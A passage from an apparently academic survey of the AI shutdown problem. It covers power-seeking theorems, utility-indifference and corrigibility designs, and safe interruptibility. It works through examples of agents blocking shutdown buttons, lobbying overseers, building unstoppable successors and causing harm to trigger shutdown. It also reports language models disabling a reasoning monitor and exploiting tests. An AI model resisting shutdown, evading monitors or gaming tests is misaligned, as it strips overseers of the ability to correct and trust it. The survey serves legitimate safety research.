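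Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Suppose that going left means immediate death and that other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions then favour another direction, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score. When the discount factor is below 1, their argument requires the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after another, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy.

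In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent's policy be optimal. They instead required the agent to be "retargetable", meaning that changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes meets this condition.

Counting permutations doesn't show how likely each reward function is in practice. Turner and colleagues note that some may be far more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find.

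### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent acquires a goal during training, and they represent this goal as a reward function. The agent's behaviour in training must be optimal for this goal, but the goal need not be the one the designers intended.

In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal is to get the coin behaves identically to one whose goal is to reach the end. If somebody moves the coin, the agent whose goal is to reach the end runs past it.

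Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. If it shuts down, it receives the off state's reward once and the run ends. If it continues, it can reach at least one *recurrent* state, a state it can keep returning to. Repeated low rewards there can add up to more than a higher one-time reward for shutting down.

For example, suppose the agent can reach a charging room in ten steps and stay there for good. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of steps it spends there is

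γ⁹ / (1 − γ) ≈ 3.9,

where an immediate visit to the off state counts as 1. If shutdown has a reward of 6, the room has a reward of 1 and every other reward is 0, shutting down is worth 6 and going to the room is worth 3.9. The agent shuts down. Now swap the two rewards. Shutting down is worth 1 and going to the room is worth about 23, so the agent stays on.

The swap doesn't change the agent's behaviour in training, because neither state occurred there and the agent can't return from the new situation to any state that did. Both goals are therefore compatible with the training. If the agent can reach n suitable recurrent states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent if n is 9. If every compatible goal is equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with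 at least that probability.

The agent must be patient enough that its discounted visits to the recurrent state exceed 1. With γ = 0.5, the charging room would count for only about 0.004 visits, and swapping the rewards would not keep the agent on. Krakovna and Kramar also assume finitely many states and actions. They describe all these conditions as simplifications and call for research into how likely they are to hold.

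They also assume that no reward is negative, which matters for the same reason as the reward range in AIXI. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and −0.1, and shutdown is the only way to end the run. Shutting down then gives a return of at least −1, while running for ever with γ = 0.99 gives at most −10. Every such goal favours shutdown, and swapping rewards doesn't change that. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't have this weakness, because in their model the agent keeps receiving the off state's reward for ever. Adding a constant to every state's reward therefore raises V_on and V_off equally.

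### Whether random goals reveal anything about real ones

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions how much follows from drawing goals at random. Gallow considers Sia, an expected utility maximiser with random desires. If she has only two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either. This is compatible with the figure of 1/(n + 1) because the two results differ in how much the agent controls.

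Suppose that staying on leads to one of nine end states. If Sia can choose which, V_on is the highest of nine random values, and being off is worth more only 10 per cent of the time. If the end state is instead picked at random, with equal probabilities, V_on is the average of the nine values. Being off is then worth more half the time, provided the distribution of values is symmetric. So random goals favour staying on only if the agent can influence which end state it reaches.

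Gallow does find that random desires bias Sia towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires, and options that give her more choices later. The bias against chance can favour shutdown, because being off is often the most predictable result. Suppose Sia can shut down or choose one of two lotteries, each with nine equally likely outcomes and none in common. If the values of all the outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, shutdown is the best of the three options about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three were certain. Averaging makes the lotteries' values less extreme, so shutdown is more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

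Staying on usually gives an agent more choices but leaves more to chance, so the biases can conflict. Gallow wrote of such cases, in a reply to critics of a draft, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out". The calculation also depends on treating the values of different outcomes as independent, but with real goals they often wouldn't be. An agent that values a world with a cup of coffee on the desk will probably also value a world with the same cup slightly further to the left.

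*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the case for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have similar subgoals. The paper accepts that the idea may be of little use for predicting how future agents will behave, but argues that it is more useful if those agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to one of these supposed subgoals, preserving an agent's present goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it still has. If the coffee robot starts wanting tea instead of coffee, for example, failing to fetch coffee no longer frustrates any of its goals.

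An expected utility maximiser can avoid this problem if it evaluates future outcomes by its present utility function. Omohundro's chess player does this, so it resists a change of goal that would make it play less chess. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, their objection is about changes of goal and doesn't affect the argument that the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown. A robot that allows its own shutdown while it still wants coffee gives up a means to a goal it has.

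Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence joins the two. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that an agent may have many goals, and that survival can help with one while hindering another. Suppose a robot values delivering coffee at 10 but would lose 12 by ignoring a request to stop. Carrying on after such a request would get the coffee delivered but would be worth −2 overall, so the robot would do better to shut down.

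Thorstad is mainly interested in agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including any that involve people's welfare. Anyone who concludes that such agents would still avoid shutdown has to assume that they care little about those goals or that other goals outweigh them. This is a fair criticism of the informal argument, but it has less force against Turner and colleagues, because each reward function they count already combines everything the agent values. Their difficulty is justifying equal weight for every permutation.

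Thorstad rejects the corresponding assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's paper, that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. A decent person will almost certainly walk away, and adding more bad options hardly changes that. People can apply what they have learned about theft to a new kind of snake. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a system could learn that it should honour requests to shut down and apply this in a new situation.

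How much damage this does depends on how strongly training favours the goals that lead to shutdown. Suppose each of these goals is at most w times as likely as each of its n counterparts. Krakovna and Kramar's argument then guarantees that the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least

n / (n + w).

If n is 9 and all the goals are equally likely, so that w is 1, this is 90 per cent. If w is 9, it falls to 50 per cent, and if w is 81, to 10 per cent. The conclusion therefore holds only if the bias towards shutdown is modest. Thorstad in effect expects a strong bias when people urgently ask a system to shut down and give good reasons. He accepts that systems perform imperfectly in new situations, and agrees with the proposal to give them ample experience of shutdown requests during training.

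## An agent built to be indifferent to its shutdown button

Indifference to shutdown rarely arises by accident, but a designer can try to build it in. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first sign of betrayal. The detonator offers little protection by itself, because an AI that plans to betray people can plan to seize it first. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful betrayal, seizing the detonator would only add a step that could go wrong, so the AI would most likely leave it alone.

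A designer who knew the utility of a successful betrayal could set the utility of destruction to the same value. Armstrong points out that such a designer would do better to make betrayal worthless. He wanted a method that works even when nobody understands the rest of the utility function.

### The three-step model

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models the problem in three steps. The agent first takes an action, a₁. Its programmers then either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The first action can change the probability of a press, for example if the agent deceives the programmers or blocks the button.

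The model has two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to state what they want. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U for an expected utility maximiser. Soares and colleagues set five requirements:

1. If somebody presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
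3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Let h be the payoff for shutting down after a press. Suppose the coffee robot expects a payoff of 10 if nobody presses the button, and the probability of a press is 0.2. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2h = 8 + 0.2h.

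If the robot can block the button completely by giving up 1 unit of utility, blocking is worth 9. The robot blocks the button whenever h is below 5. This is the same inequality as for the coffee robot, with h as the value of being off.

If h is high, the robot has the opposite incentive. Suppose it can alarm the programmers, which raises the probability of a press to 0.6 but lowers the robot's utility by 1 if nobody presses. Alarming them is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6h = 3.6 + 0.6h, which is more than 8 + 0.2h whenever h is above 11. Soares and colleagues consider this case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that somebody else presses it.

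The robot therefore leaves the button alone if h is between 5 and 11. The range narrows as the robot loses less reward by interfering. If it loses only 0.1 by blocking the button or alarming the programmers, h has to be between 9.5 and 10.1. Only h = 10, the reward the robot expects if nobody presses the button, gives it no reason to interfere however small the loss is.

A designer can't fix the payoff for shutdown at 10 in the program, because the agent's prospects under U_N may be unknown when the designer builds it, and they change as it works. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more under U_N, so the old payoff for shutdown is too low and the agent has a reason to resist shutdown.

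Soares and colleagues also reject explicit penalties for deceiving programmers or blocking the button, like the safeguards LeCun later proposed. Penalties would leave the agent searching for loopholes, and they think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is bound to fail. They compare adding penalties to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They have similar doubts about making the agent uncertain of its utility function.

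### A correction that balances the two cases

Their main proposal, adapted from Armstrong, is to have the agent calculate the right payoff itself. It adds a correction f(a₁) to the shutdown utility:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] is the normal utility the agent expects after taking action a₁, given that nobody presses the button. After a press, the correction adds this amount to the agent's utility and subtracts the utility it expects from U_S.

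To see that this makes the agent indifferent, write x for E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] and p for the probability of a press after a₁. If nobody presses, the agent expects x. If somebody does, it expects

E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + f(a₁) = x,

because the two U_S terms cancel. Its expected utility before it knows which will happen is

(1 − p)x + px = x.

The expected utility no longer depends on the probability p, so the agent won't give up any utility for an action that only changes the chance of a press.

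The corrected agent chooses its first action exactly as an agent with utility function U_N would if it were certain that nobody would press the button, because x is the utility that agent would expect. After a press, a₁ has already been taken and f(a₁) is a constant, so the corrected agent maximises U_S and shuts down.

Suppose the coffee robot gets a U_S of 1 for shutting down. If it leaves the button alone, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so it expects 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. If it blocks the button, it loses 1 and expects 9. It therefore leaves the button alone, even if the probability of a press rises from 0.2 to 0.9.

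### Successors that nobody can stop

The agent does not care whether the things it builds will stop. Soares and colleagues describe a construction project in which the agent writes the software for heavy machinery and could make the machinery halt safely when somebody presses the button. They prove that the agent won't accept any loss of U_N to do so, however low U_S would be if the machinery kept running.

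Suppose including a stop function lowers U_N from 10 to 9.99. After a press, U_S is 1 if everything stops and −1,000 if the machinery carries on. With the stop function, the agent expects 9.99 if nobody presses the button and 1 + (9.99 − 1) = 9.99 if somebody does. Without it, the agent expects 10 if nobody presses and −1,000 + (10 + 1,000) = 10 if somebody does. The correction, shown in brackets, fully offsets the −1,000, so the agent leaves out the stop function to gain 0.01.

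The same calculation applies when the agent rewrites its own code. It won't make any effort to keep its own shutdown behaviour.

Choosing different numbers can't fix this. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed will leave out the stop function, because a U_N maximiser would. The requirement to keep successors stoppable therefore conflicts with the requirement to otherwise maximise U_N, and somebody has to decide how much normal utility the agent should give up for stoppability. Soares and colleagues note that the agent shouldn't preserve stoppability "at all costs", since it might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

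Shutting down is also hard to define for an agent in the middle of a large project. If the agent is putting up a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby. Taking the building down could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

### The coin and the arm

The second failure is that the agent has an incentive to make bad luck trigger its own shutdown. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected U_N is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Then, if the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if building it reduced U_N by 4.

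The arm does not affect the coin. It helps the agent because the correction depends only on the first action, so the agent receives the same compensation after every press, including one that follows tails. The agent is indifferent to the overall probability of a press but not to which events a press is correlated with.

With an arm like this, the agent would accept terrible gambles. A one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 is worth 0.001, but the agent values it at 1,000 if the arm presses the button after every loss. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever it is unlucky, so that the programmers press the button. And if the programmers tended to shut the agent down after what it considers very good news, it would have a reason to change them.

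Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. Critics object that this theory recommends "managing the news", which means choosing actions because they would be good signs rather than because they bring about anything good. Soares and colleagues think some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this failure, but that the problem of successors is harder.

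Armstrong's original method avoids the trick with the coin because it applies to a narrower case. It makes the AI indifferent to the result of a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, which then sets off the explosives with very high probability. Among possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement, the method shifts the utilities of those where the result is 1 until their average equals the average of those where the result is 0. An AI that has already lost a coin toss therefore values being destroyed only as much as surviving with that loss, so destruction doesn't make up for it.

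Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays fixed. If the AI discovered that a result of 0 was impossible, the method would have to average utility over worlds that can't occur, which means dividing zero by zero. The 2015 correction has the same weakness, since E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] is undefined for an agent certain that the button will be pressed. Armstrong also warned that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference, for instance by raising the utility of betrayal in worlds where the measurement never happens.

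Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online survey of these attempts, describes other ways of combining the two functions. In one, the agent gives U_N a fixed weight of 0.75 and U_S a fixed weight of 0.25, whatever the true probability of a press. If an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth, this agent takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. No press then means no strike, and the agent gives that case a weight of 0.75, so it acts as if it had reduced the chance of a strike to 25 per cent.

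Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered letting the agent use the true probability of a press, but choose only actions that remain best when that probability is held fixed. In the asteroid example there may be no such action. If a press is unlikely, the agent prefers to press the button after a strike. That makes a press almost certain, and the agent then prefers to press it after a miss, which makes a press unlikely again. A second version cuts the causal links between the button and earlier events, so the agent sees no point in tying a press to the asteroid. According to Arbital, this agent may also misbehave in other ways, because it might give the actual world a very low probability.

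### Holtman's car factory

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extends indifference from destruction to a change of goal. Armstrong starts with an agent that gives equal weight to valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask its programmers which value is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths. By its current values, these are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong's indifferent agent maximises one utility function before a change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

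*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) built on this work using a simulated car factory. At each step, an agent can make ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, the people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button, after which each petrol car is worth −2. The agent can also make nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

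Without a correction to its rewards, the agent lobbies people to delay pressing the button. If each round of lobbying postpones the press by five steps, the agent lobbies every fifth step and people never press the button. A designer can remove this incentive by changing the rewards, but the new values must be exact. In one set of simulations, the agent stops lobbying if an electric car is worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

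Holtman's agent calculates its correction at the moment of the press, from the state the world is then in. The correction is

V(normal) − V(after press),

where V(normal) is what an agent with the normal reward function could expect from that state onwards, and V(after press) is what an agent with the new reward function could expect. With this correction, the simulated agent makes petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones, however powerful its lobbying is.

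Holtman's correction doesn't assume that nobody presses the button, so the agent can't use the button to avoid the effects of bad luck. Holtman tested this with a gamble that doubles one step's production if the agent wins and reduces it to nothing if it loses. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button after a loss. An agent with the 2015 correction gambles even when its chance of winning is 0.3. Holtman's agent is indifferent at 0.5 and gambles only at better odds. But when the odds are good it still builds the arm, which carries no penalty in this simulation, and so causes the button to be pressed. Holtman's remedy is to attach a high penalty to building the arm and let the agent gamble without it.

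Indifference does not protect against small incentives of this sort. In another simulation, the agent leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it means making 1 per cent fewer cars in that step, but may do either if it means making 1 per cent more. Holtman suggests making interference harder by requiring a stream of signed messages from a control centre, each giving the agent permission to carry on as normal. People can then "press the button" by stopping the messages, and the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre to prevent this.

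Holtman's model also makes the reward function part of the world, where the agent or something else can change it. Like Omohundro's chess player, the agent then usually has a reason to keep its present function. In the 2015 model the agent has no reason to protect its utility function, because nothing can alter it.

This reason also applies to the shutdown function, which takes effect after a press. Suppose normal work is worth 10, and an agent with an intact shutdown function would score 1 on it. After a press, the agent gets 1 + 10 − 1 = 10. If it had corrupted the shutdown function and its behaviour scored only −3 on the original, it would get −3 + 10 − 1 = 6. The subtracted term stays at 1 because it measures what an agent with the intact function could achieve. So the agent has a reason not to corrupt the function as long as there is some chance of a press.

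If the agent builds an assembly line that nobody can stop, even an intact shutdown function can achieve less. The subtracted term falls too, so the agent is again indifferent. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 at every step in which the achievable shutdown utility is below a minimum. With this penalty, the simulated agent builds a second petrol-car line only if it can stop that line. The penalty doesn't cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown function counts only finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies mainly on the expectation that an advanced agent will want to be able to redirect its helpers anyway.

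Holtman proves that the agent switches to its shutdown behaviour after a press, and acts before it as if it had only the normal function plus this penalty. The first version of the proof has three conditions:

- the agent's best action always leaves its reward function unchanged;
- the rewards don't depend on which function the agent is running;
- nothing in the physical world can detect which function it is running.

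The last condition blocks an odd form of cheating. If a device could detect an agent running only the shutdown function and sabotage that agent's electric-car production, the subtracted term would fall and the real agent's compensation after a press would rise. The device would never affect the real agent's production, because the real agent runs the combined function. In simulations, the agent builds such a device and then lobbies for an earlier press. A revised correction removes the need for the second and third conditions.

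The first condition can't be guaranteed. In one simulation, an outside force offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With an additional penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refuses 5,004 and accepts 5,006. A larger penalty would cause other problems, as the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, or give in to blackmailers who threatened to change its reward function.

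Even when everything works, the agent plans badly for the button press. In one case it gives up a step of production just before the press to improve the petrol-car line, although it knows when the press will come and never uses the improved line. Holtman (2020) calls this sort of effect "bureaucratic blindness" in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. The design in that paper replaces the single button with a terminal through which people can repeatedly update the agent's utility function or force it to switch itself off. This design partly, and sometimes fully, suppresses the agent's incentive to interfere. An agent can satisfy all five requirements from 2015 and still lobby for other reasons.

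### Hudson's option to refuse

Holtman compensates an agent for being stopped. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), which develops a proposal from October 2025, instead lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty and rewards it for not refusing.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target. A tile on the way has a 50 per cent chance of sending a shutdown request. The robot can also make a detour to a button that disables the tile, which reduces its reward by 1. If the robot is free to refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If its designers forbid refusal, going straight has an expected reward of 5 and the detour has 9, so it disables the tile. If they reward it for shutting down, it may wait on the tile until a request arrives.

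Hudson keeps the option to refuse and changes the reward in two ways. For each action, the robot receives what it would expect to achieve under the original goal if it refused all requests, even if it accepts them. It also receives a small bonus for being willing to accept. With a bonus of 1, the values are as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
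| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the tile, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus for its willingness even if nobody asks.

The robot must also be *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about the reward for its current action (its discount factor is 0). Long-term planning enters only through the predictions that set this reward. The robot receives the reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so it loses nothing if it is later switched off. An agent with a correction term still cares about the future, and is indifferent because the term balances that concern.

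Hudson proves that the transformed agent has no incentive to avoid changes sent through approved channels. Until somebody requests a change, it performs as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly. Both results require that the original goal place no value on the agent having any particular goal. The performance result also requires that an action's effects not depend on which goal the agent has, apart from the possibility that the goal changes. Preventing a request must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise it would be no worse than the intended behaviour.

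To cover successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that lack the same property. This assumes that designers can list the actions that would create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to others. The difficulty that Soares and colleagues found therefore becomes one of recognising successors. An agent trained this way would give up some reward to keep its successors correctable, but only when the action that creates them is on the list.

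Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a grid with a target and two tiles that could each shut the agent down, only one of which was an approved channel. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted approved shutdown in 89 per cent of tests in one version of the grid and 92 per cent in another. These rates were close to the maximum, because the approved tile sent a request only 90 per cent of the time. The other agents accepted in fewer than 10 per cent of tests. Incentives alone don't explain their low rates, since one group mostly refused even though it got a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target. All the agents had first trained on examples in which they refused.

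Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning, and that they would be shut down before producing any code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave them the goal of passing the tests and told them they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, though they still exploited the tests in about 92 per cent of cases. This shows that the models could follow a description of the transformed goal, but Hudson leaves open how well they would learn it in training.

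### Learning algorithms that overlook interruptions

Some simple learning agents don't need compensation, because of how they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes in matters more, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. If the robot learns that going outside often leads to an interruption and no reward, it has more reason to stay inside, which its designers didn't intend.

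They give a numerical example with a discount factor of 0.5. A safe action earns 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8. Another course earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but passes through a state where people may interrupt the agent, in which case it earns nothing for that step. If they interrupt it at least half the time, the expected total is at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses the safe action and avoids them.

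"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as *safely interruptible* if, despite many past interruptions, its own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learning algorithm has this property can depend on one detail of how it estimates an action's value. *Q-learning* adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action available next, while *Sarsa* adds it to the discounted value of the action the agent actually takes next.

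Suppose the robot steps outside and gets no immediate reward. The best next action is worth 10, but a person forces the robot to take one worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning moves its estimate for stepping outside towards 9, as if the person hadn't intervened. Sarsa moves it towards 0. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

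These proofs assume a finite Markov decision process in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. The probability of interruption can approach 1 over time but can't start at 1, since the agent might then never explore enough. The results therefore apply only to an agent that resumes work after each interruption, because a permanent shutdown would end its learning. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result that holds on average over time for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

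News reports treated the paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem. Arbital objects that Q-learning is interruptible because it can't represent being interrupted, and that a more general intelligence probably could. A Q-learning robot is like a coffee robot whose model of the world has no off switch, whereas the agent of Soares and colleagues can predict that its button will be pressed and still choose as if it won't be.

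People sometimes want an agent to plan for interruptions rather than act as if none will happen. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people stop for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should arrange its work to minimise the damage from the stop. They think this case may require a completely different solution.

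## An agent that can prevent, allow or cause its shutdown: which axioms matter

The coffee robot assigns a number to every outcome and maximises the expected total. An agent that doesn't do this can still have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley (2024) makes this precise with three theorems in *The shutdown problem*. The theorems assume conditions on how an agent compares its prospects, and two of them don't require utilities.

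### A choice that changes only the chance of a press

Let the coffee robot choose between three actions. If it picks Leave, people keep full control of the button, and the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a press. Prevent lowers that chance to 5 per cent, and Press raises it to 60 per cent. In general the probabilities are g for Leave, a lower f for Prevent and a higher h for Press. (Thornley's own name for Press is "Cause", and it covers any attempt to bring a press about.)

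After the robot chooses, either the button goes down and the robot shuts down at once, or the button stays up and the robot carries on. The robot's action affects only how likely each result is. Trying to jam the button takes no time and spills no coffee, so the earlier calculation applies with the cost c set to 0.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an agent's life, and a *lottery* is a set of probabilities over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The lottery the robot expects if the button stays up is its *unpressed prospect*, and the one it expects if the button goes down is its *pressed prospect*. For the coffee robot, these are coffee and no coffee, respectively.

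### Six conditions on the agent's preferences

The first theorem assumes six things about the agent.

- *Menu-independence*: the agent's ranking of two options does not depend on what else it could choose. If the robot prefers making coffee to making tea, it still does when it could also fetch water.
- *Transitivity*: if the robot finds coffee at least as good as tea, and tea at least as good as water, it finds coffee at least as good as water.
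- *Monotonicity*: the agent prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers. If the robot would rather deliver coffee than not, it prefers a 95 per cent chance of delivering it to an 80 per cent chance.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: moving probability between results that the agent likes equally makes no difference to it. Suppose the robot does not mind whether it uses a red cup or a blue one. Then a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of red, 40 per cent of blue and 50 per cent of no coffee is exactly as good as one with 30, 20 and 50 per cent.
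- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step after each action, and judges the actions by those predictions. If the robot expects to deliver coffee whenever the button stays up, it treats Prevent as a 95 per cent chance of coffee.
- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to prevent or cause a press. It may care a great deal whether the button goes down, but not about having interfered.

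Menu-independence and monotonicity are Thorstad's names for what Thornley calls Option Set Independence and Better Chances. Philosophers have challenged several of these conditions, including transitivity and backward induction. Thorstad leaves those challenges aside and disputes only the last condition and what follows from the theorem.

### From preference to interference

Under these conditions, an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers its unpressed prospect to its pressed one, and reliably chooses Press if it has the opposite preference.

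To prove this, Thornley first compares the robot delivering coffee after Prevent with the robot delivering coffee after Leave or Press. These futures differ only in what the robot did about the button, and the robot is indifferent to that. The condition about shifting probability extends this indifference from single trajectories to lotteries. The robot is therefore indifferent between the three versions of its unpressed prospect, and between the three versions of its pressed prospect. By transitivity, if it prefers one unpressed version to one pressed version, it prefers every unpressed version to every pressed version.

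By backward induction, the robot then treats its three actions as different chances of the same two results. Prevent gives a 95 per cent chance of coffee, Leave 80 per cent and Press 40 per cent. By monotonicity it prefers the highest chance of coffee, so it chooses Prevent.

The robot can rank the three actions without assigning utilities to outcomes. If coffee is worth 10 and no coffee 0, the actions have expected utilities of 9.5, 8 and 4, but a robot that only slightly prefers coffee to no coffee ranks them in the same order. The robot that earns 3 for a task with running costs of 5 prefers its pressed prospect, so it chooses Press.

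To be sure that an agent with such a preference will leave the button alone, a designer has to make it violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley finds none that is easy to give up. An agent without backward induction would not think even one step ahead, and it is hard to see how it could be useful. Monotonicity seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. An agent might still be useful without transitivity or the condition about shifting probability, but Thornley doesn't see how dropping either would make it easier to shut down.

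Agents with Armstrong's correction term violate menu-independence. Suppose a robot's compensation for shutting down equals the best it could otherwise have achieved. If it could only make tea, worth 1, it is indifferent between making tea and shutting down. If it could also make coffee, worth 2, the compensation rises to 2 and the robot prefers shutting down to making tea. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise, but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found, such as the agent's indifference to whether its successors can be stopped.

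### Why a balance between on and off is fragile

An agent with no preference between its two prospects would have no reason to choose Prevent or Press. Thornley's second theorem concerns how easily an agent can come to prefer one prospect to the other. It keeps the assumptions of menu-independence and transitivity and adds *completeness*, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one to the other or finds them equally good.

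Suppose such an agent has no preference between lotteries X and Y. Then it ranks every lottery better than X above Y, and every lottery worse than X below Y. The same holds with X and Y swapped. This is because completeness requires the agent to find X and Y equally good, and by transitivity, anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. Among lives of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can like at most one long life exactly as much as a given short life, because it never likes two long lives equally. So it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and prefers one life to the other in at least 30. If it distinguished 100 levels of success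 instead of six, it could be indifferent in at most 1 per cent of the pairs.

A designer could give the agent fewer such preferences by making it less discriminating, but an agent that didn't care whether it discovered four facts or five couldn't be relied on to discover five. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes the exact balance between a short and a long trajectory as a "knife edge". The agent gains a reason to resist shutdown if the long trajectory improves at all, or to seek shutdown if the short one does.

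The theorem does not determine whether an agent will seek or avoid shutdown. A fact-finder that preferred every short life to every long one would satisfy all the conditions and would seek shutdown. The count of 30 pairs out of 36 also does not determine how often an agent will want to interfere, since that depends on which pairs it has to choose between.

### What a patient agent will pay

An agent that interferes with the button usually gives something up, if only time it could spend on its task. The third theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice. It assigns a number to how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. It assumes that the agent is indifferent between trajectories that match both in these numbers and in when the button is pressed, and that its preferences are again menu-independent, transitive and complete.

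The remaining assumption is patience. A patient agent will give up some amount, e, at an earlier step in return for a large enough gain later. It will also turn down an extra e at the earlier step if taking it would lead to a large enough loss later. By the theorem, an agent that meets both conditions would give up e either to keep running past a later press or to ensure that press happens.

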